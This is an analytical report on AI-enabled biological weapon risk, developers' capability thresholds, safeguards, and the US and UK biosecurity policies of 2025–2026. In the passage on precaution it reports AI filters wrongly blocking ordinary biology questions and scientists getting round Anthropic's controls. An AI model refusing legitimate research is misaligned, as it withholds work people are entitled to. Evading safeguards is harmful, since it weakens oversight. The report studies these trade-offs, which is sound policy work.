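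Dark Winter, the 2001 smallpox exercise, drew attention to a shortage of vaccine doses, which officials could measure. To measure performance, organisers would need to run a scenario many times with different teams, let the teams' decisions change the outcome, and record how long those decisions took. It is unclear whether practice reduces deaths. Ledesma and colleagues found no statistically significant link between COVID-19 mortality and the GHS Index's indicator for exercising response plans.

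### Whether capacity has grown since 2020

The index is a poor measure of the trend. The top score fell from 83.5 in the 2019 edition to 75.9 in 2021, but the number of indicators rose from 34 to 37 and the two editions are not directly comparable. The 2021 scores also predate the largest recent changes in funding.

For the United States, the clearest figures come from Think Global Health's summary of the president's budget request for fiscal year 2026. The percentages below are calculated from the dollar changes in that summary.

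| American programme | Request for 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Development of emergency drugs and vaccines (BARDA) | $654 million | −36% |
| Project BioShield | $725 million | −12% |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $750 million | −22% |
| Modernising disease surveillance | $328 million | +10% |

Congress decides what the government spends, so these figures show the administration's priorities, not the final budget. The administration favours earlier warning, including a proposed "Biothreat Radar" that would detect new pathogens within 24 hours, but would reduce money for the drugs, vaccines and supplies needed to respond to a warning. It also proposes cutting $3.6 billion from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main national public health agency.

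Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (August 2026) describes the American public health sector as "hollowed-out", but the US health department told Axios that the country "remains fully equipped to respond to emerging public health threats". The department cited its handling of a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship and the Ebola emergency in Africa. Those outbreaks are a limited test, because neither required the country to vaccinate or treat millions of its own people. A former senior health official told Axios that AI and biotechnology give the country a better chance against a pandemic than it had in 2020. The official could be right about the technology even if the agencies that would use it have become weaker.

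International funding for preparedness rose and then came under threat. In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues reported unprecedented increases in aid to help low- and middle-income countries prepare for pandemics. The 2026 US budget request would cut $6.2 billion from the global health programmes of the country's foreign aid agency. The United States has also withdrawn its funding from the WHO, which once provided about a fifth of the organisation's resources. Think Global Health puts the WHO's shortfall at $2.5 billion and reports that it has delayed surveillance work and cut staff. Meanwhile, 124 countries have approved a new pandemic agreement that gives the WHO more to do. If these cuts slow the discovery of an outbreak in a country with few laboratories, well-prepared countries will also have less time to respond.

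## How AI developers and governments use these models

Before an AI company releases a model, it has to decide how much help with biology the public should get from it. Companies mostly do this with thresholds rather than by calculating expected deaths. A threshold describes what a model must be able to do before the company applies stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls this an "if-then" commitment. If a model's biological skills could help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company adds safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. A threat model can help the company decide where to set the threshold and estimate how much danger there is once a model crosses it.

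### The attackers and harms that companies have in mind

The OpenAI entries below describe its framework of April 2025, and the Google DeepMind entry describes its framework of September 2025.

| Threshold | Whom the AI would help | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
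| Anthropic, CB-2 | Anyone who lacks world-leading specialists, because the AI could stand in for them | Novel chemical or biological weapons |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the AI can do all the work itself | Novel threats, and known ones if the AI needs no human help |
| Google DeepMind, uplift | Attackers with low to medium resources | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" |

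Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for putting an existing danger within reach of more people and a higher one for making the worst attacks worse. CB-1 describes people like the science graduates in Righetti's model. Because CB-1 gives no number for "significantly help", the phrase could mean the hypothetical trial result that triples the chance of an epidemic in that model, or the roughly 1.4-fold improvement that the Active Site trial estimated for a typical task, which would raise the chance only slightly.

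Anthropic decided that an early version of its Mythos model had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards). Anthropic's reasons were that the model gave specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time, and that it combined knowledge from different fields well. This is good evidence that the model knows enough to help, but weaker evidence that the people named in the threshold could use that help, since the novices in the Active Site trial often couldn't turn a model's knowledge into finished work. In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5, which met the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons.

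The company responded to the Mythos finding with real-time conversation filters, controls on who may be exempt from them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft. With these in place, it described the catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible". One reader could take that phrase to mean a 0.01% chance a year, and another a 1% chance.

Anthropic has also changed the wording of its higher threshold, CB-2, which used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert members. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that it now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that could greatly help a moderately resourced expert team without being able to replace world-leading specialists would seem to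 meet only the old wording.

A company also has to choose whether to judge a model by average or top test scores. In 2025, Anthropic ran a planning exercise on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model and treated a score of 80% as the threshold for a substantial increase in risk. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that one employee using the model scored 91%, but the average was below 80%. The average is the right figure if attackers resemble the people tested, but the top scores are more informative if attackers are unusually able or persistent, as Righetti expects the successful ones to be.

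### What the thresholds assume about society's response

None of these five definitions mentions how quickly doctors would notice an outbreak, whether a vaccine would be ready or how well hospitals would cope. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that follows from defining their thresholds by the help a chatbot gives an attacker, which a new vaccine factory wouldn't change.

Google DeepMind's definition differs because expected harm includes deaths, and deaths depend on how society responds. Anyone applying it has to assume some level of detection and medical care, even if they don't state it. Two evaluators could agree about a model's abilities but disagree about whether it meets the definition because one expects an outbreak like SARS and the other expects one like COVID-19.

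The companies do discuss public defences, but separately from their thresholds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic proposed a policy framework for governments in June 2026, with one part on what developers must do and another on how society can prepare for biological and cyber threats. OpenAI published a biodefence plan the same month, arguing that societies must build resilience faster than AI raises the risk. Neither proposal makes a developer's safeguards depend on how well society's preparations are going.

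Companies already accept that their obligations can depend on what competitors do as well as on their own models. OpenAI considers other developers' behaviour through "marginal risk", the risk its model adds to what is already available. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Making thresholds also depend on society's defences would extend the same principle.

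Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show where those defences would enter. They want companies to share a minimum standard that outsiders can check, and for deliberate misuse they base it on expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI and take the difference. They then multiply the difference by a factor that depends on how people access the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's own service, lower if the company vets its users, and possibly higher than 1 if anyone can download the model. Detection, hospitals and vaccines belong in harm per success.

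For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues could work through an example, though they held harm per success fixed in the main calculation. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to support any number. They consider this result useful because it shows which evidence is missing. Without such numbers, nobody can yet check whether Anthropic's CB-1 and Google DeepMind's threshold represent the same amount of risk.

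California and New York laws set numerical thresholds for harm, not capability. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Righetti's model includes only attacks that cause at least 10,000 deaths, so a developer who used it to comply with these laws would miss most of the smaller attacks they cover.

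### A fixed line or a moving one

Suppose a government made safeguards compulsory for any AI model that adds more than 5,000 expected deaths a year. The table uses Righetti's point values to show what success rate science graduates would have to reach in the laboratory, up from 1% today, for an AI model to hit that limit. Everything else in his model stays the same.

| State of society's defences | Deaths per epidemic | Laboratory success at which safeguards begin |
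|---|---|---|
| As Righetti assumes | 2.5 million | 7% |
| Response improves and halves the toll | 1.25 million | 14% |
| Response decays and the toll doubles | 5 million | 4% |

A fixed threshold would stay at 7% in all three cases. Its main advantage is that outsiders can check whether it has been crossed. An auditor can repeat a laboratory trial or a question set and get roughly the same answer, whatever they think of the health service. Companies can't avoid the threshold by making optimistic assumptions about vaccines, and they know in advance what will trigger it.

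The argument for a moving threshold is that people care about deaths, and the same 7% leads to four times as many extra deaths in the bottom row as in the middle one. A fixed threshold would keep restricting useful research for much less benefit if vaccines and hospitals improved enough, and would be too loose if they got worse. It is cautious only while defences stay the same or improve, though its supporters usually describe it as the cautious choice.

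A moving threshold requires somebody to certify the defences, and tests of a country's preparedness are even less reliable than tests of AI models. The United States had the top preparedness score before COVID-19 but then did worse than most other high-income countries. A developer that had relaxed its safeguards because of that score would have relied on capacity that the country failed to use.

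Response capacity can also disappear after developers or governments have based a decision on it. The US administration's 2026 budget request would cut the national stockpile of emergency medicines by more than a fifth. If capacity falls, a company can switch its filters back on, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Companies also sell the same model in many countries, so a threshold based on Britain's hospitals could be wrong for most places where an outbreak might begin.

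A middle course is to use a risk model to decide where the fixed line should be, then test AI models against it. Anterola and colleagues take this approach, following a 2024 proposal by Koessler and colleagues, and say their calculation should not decide releases directly. Reviewers could then tighten the line as soon as a country's defences weakened, and loosen it only after a real outbreak had shown that they had improved. This would protect against overconfidence but give up some of the benefit of better defences.

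Fixed thresholds can also change when a developer revises its policy. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. Version 3.0 dropped the company's unfinished category for cyber attacks. Version 3.1 made smaller changes, which Anthropic described as minor, after readers asked for clearer language in two places. A threshold that changes through rewording is as unstable as one adjusted to reflect actual harm, but its changes aren't tied to that harm.

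### Acting before the evidence is in

Developers strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models had helped anyone make a weapon. In February, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July, it treated its new ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and called this a precaution. Anthropic had already applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for requiring them.

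Whether to require safeguards depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. The Active Site trial's estimate for a typical task, for example, was compatible with AI multiplying novices' success by 2.62 or cutting it by about a quarter. That result would lead to safeguards under a rule that requires them unless tests rule out serious uplift, but not under a rule that requires them only if tests show uplift. Small, inconclusive studies will therefore nearly always support the side without the burden of proof, so a company that wanted to avoid restrictions under the second rule would have a reason to keep its trials small.

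Defenders of precaution cite the number of lives at stake. On Righetti's point values, his main AI scenario adds about 24,000 expected deaths a year. If a developer thought there was a 10% chance that its model had this effect, safeguards that removed half of the added risk would save about 1,200 lives a year on average. At a 1% chance, they would save about 120. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because a trial takes months and unmistakable evidence would come only from an attack.

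Critics reply that the 10% is a guess, and that multiplying a guess by a large enough death toll can justify almost any restriction. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs may not work, and that some people think enthusiasts exaggerate what AI can do in biology. Others distrust the motives behind calls for regulation. CSIS cites Vice President JD Vance's warning that heavy rules can crush start-ups and protect the large companies that ask for them, although CSIS considers the safety worry justified for bioweapons. One company's safeguards also do less good if an attacker can get equivalent help elsewhere.

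The drawbacks of precaution are easier to observe than its benefits. According to Hindustan Times, Claude Fable 5's filters blocked many ordinary biology questions when Anthropic released the model, and an update in August 2026 cut these mistaken blocks by about 85%. Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when attackers are rare. If ten of every million biology conversations are malicious, a filter that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop about 10,000 innocent conversations. An 85% cut would still leave about 1,500, or more than 160 for each malicious conversation caught.

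Filters wrongly block some people who work on vaccines and diagnostics, so a strict filter can weaken the defences that would limit an outbreak. Companies have responded by giving vetted scientists fuller access. In September 2026, Anthropic began extending such access to life scientists and also described practising scientists who had got round its controls. Vetting reduces the harm that filters do to legitimate research, but the company must then rely on its judgement of people as well as of questions.

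The 2025 decisions look reasonable as temporary measures, since developers can loosen a filter later and the possible harm is irreversible. This argument weakens the longer a restriction lasts without trials to test whether it is justified.

### RAND's nine measures

Governments have more options than developers because they can intervene at every step that could lead to an AI-enabled attack. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) maps these steps and proposes nine measures to interrupt them.

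| Measures | Purpose | Links they mainly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Three on access | Protect openly released models, and manage access to dangerous information and sensitive AI systems | People able to act |
| One on screening | Check customers and orders for materials that could go into a weapon | Success |
| Three on deterrence | Provide early warning, identify attackers and respond quickly to outbreaks | Attempts, take-off, deaths |
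| Two on detecting misuse | Monitor the use of AI models and share warning signs between companies and governments | Success |

The strategy uses a mix of measures because attackers differ in resources and skill. RAND expects limits on materials and information to disrupt a lone individual with little money or skill. A state or a well-funded group could overcome many of those limits, so against them the strategy relies more on making an attack costly or likely to be traced.

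If nine independent measures each stopped 30% of attempts, about 4% would get through. If only three of them worked against a particular attacker, about 34% would. The true figure could be higher still, because one failure can weaken several measures at once. For example, if a company's monitoring breaks down, it also has no warnings to share. RAND's claim that the nine together could "meaningfully lower" the risk is plausible, but a government choosing between them would need a separate estimate for each.

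Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, told RAND's podcast that it concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. She puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, which would imply a threshold of about 70 million deaths. The main scenarios in Righetti's model stop at 10 million deaths, so the two analyses concern mostly different events. A measure could be very effective against a lone novice but do little about the disasters that RAND's strategy addresses.

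RAND lists rapid outbreak response among the measures meant to deter attackers, although the evidence for it concerns whether outbreaks take off and how many people die, rather than deterrence. RAND also argues for starting early because some safeguards will take years to build, and warns that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

### Britain's investment in detection and vaccines

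The British government's newest funding goes to the later links in the chain. On 24 October 2026, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will operate as an independent non-profit with £100 million of public funding. Its first two tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

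OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised up to another £200 million, in credits and model access rather than cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). Credits can help researchers design a vaccine or search hospital data for unusual patterns, but they can't pay for a factory or for nurses to run a clinical trial.

The UK government will spend £65 million on surveillance and countermeasures for priority pathogens, in addition to £100 million for an AI biosecurity lab, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. This brings the wider National AI Biosecurity Initiative to £165 million. The government is also giving £120 million more to its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, so it is funding research into tools attackers might use as well as defences.

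The Cabinet Office's announcement contains no target for how much time the lab should save. A target would make the programme much easier to judge. The lab will also work with Britain's medicines regulator to prepare for emergencies. That work could shorten the stages after a vaccine is designed, where most of the delay occurs.

### American rules for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from companies, and some have machines that make it on site. Checking these orders is meant to keep dangerous genetic material from people with no good reason to have it. Some companies began taking precautions after researchers made poliovirus chemically in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by government and industry.

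In 2024, the White House required recipients of federal research funding to use suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids that screen their orders, as set out in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement framework, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

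The new policy requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, check orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report orders that raise concern and keep records for at least eight years. The rules take full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years.

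In Righetti's model, screening would lower the share of people who get past practical obstacles. If it halved that share for novices and made no difference to trained biologists, the chance of an epidemic would fall by about 12% today and by about 40% in the AI scenario, where novices account for most of the risk. Screening could therefore reduce risk more as AI improves, even if it seems to achieve little now. However, the halving is not based on any measurement, and it is a generous assumption given this policy's coverage.

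The policy applies only to federally funded work, and NTI wants Congress to extend it to every supplier. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked for screening to be required by law. Bills in both chambers would do this. The specialists who told the Forecasting Research Institute that safeguards could remove most of the added risk were assuming mandatory screening in all the major economies and tight controls on AI models, so their estimate can't be applied to the American policy alone.

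NIST must also write the standards and test the suppliers with whatever money is available. Drew Endy of Stanford University sees the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but doubts that the funding is secure, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one of many tools. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also save lives in a natural pandemic.
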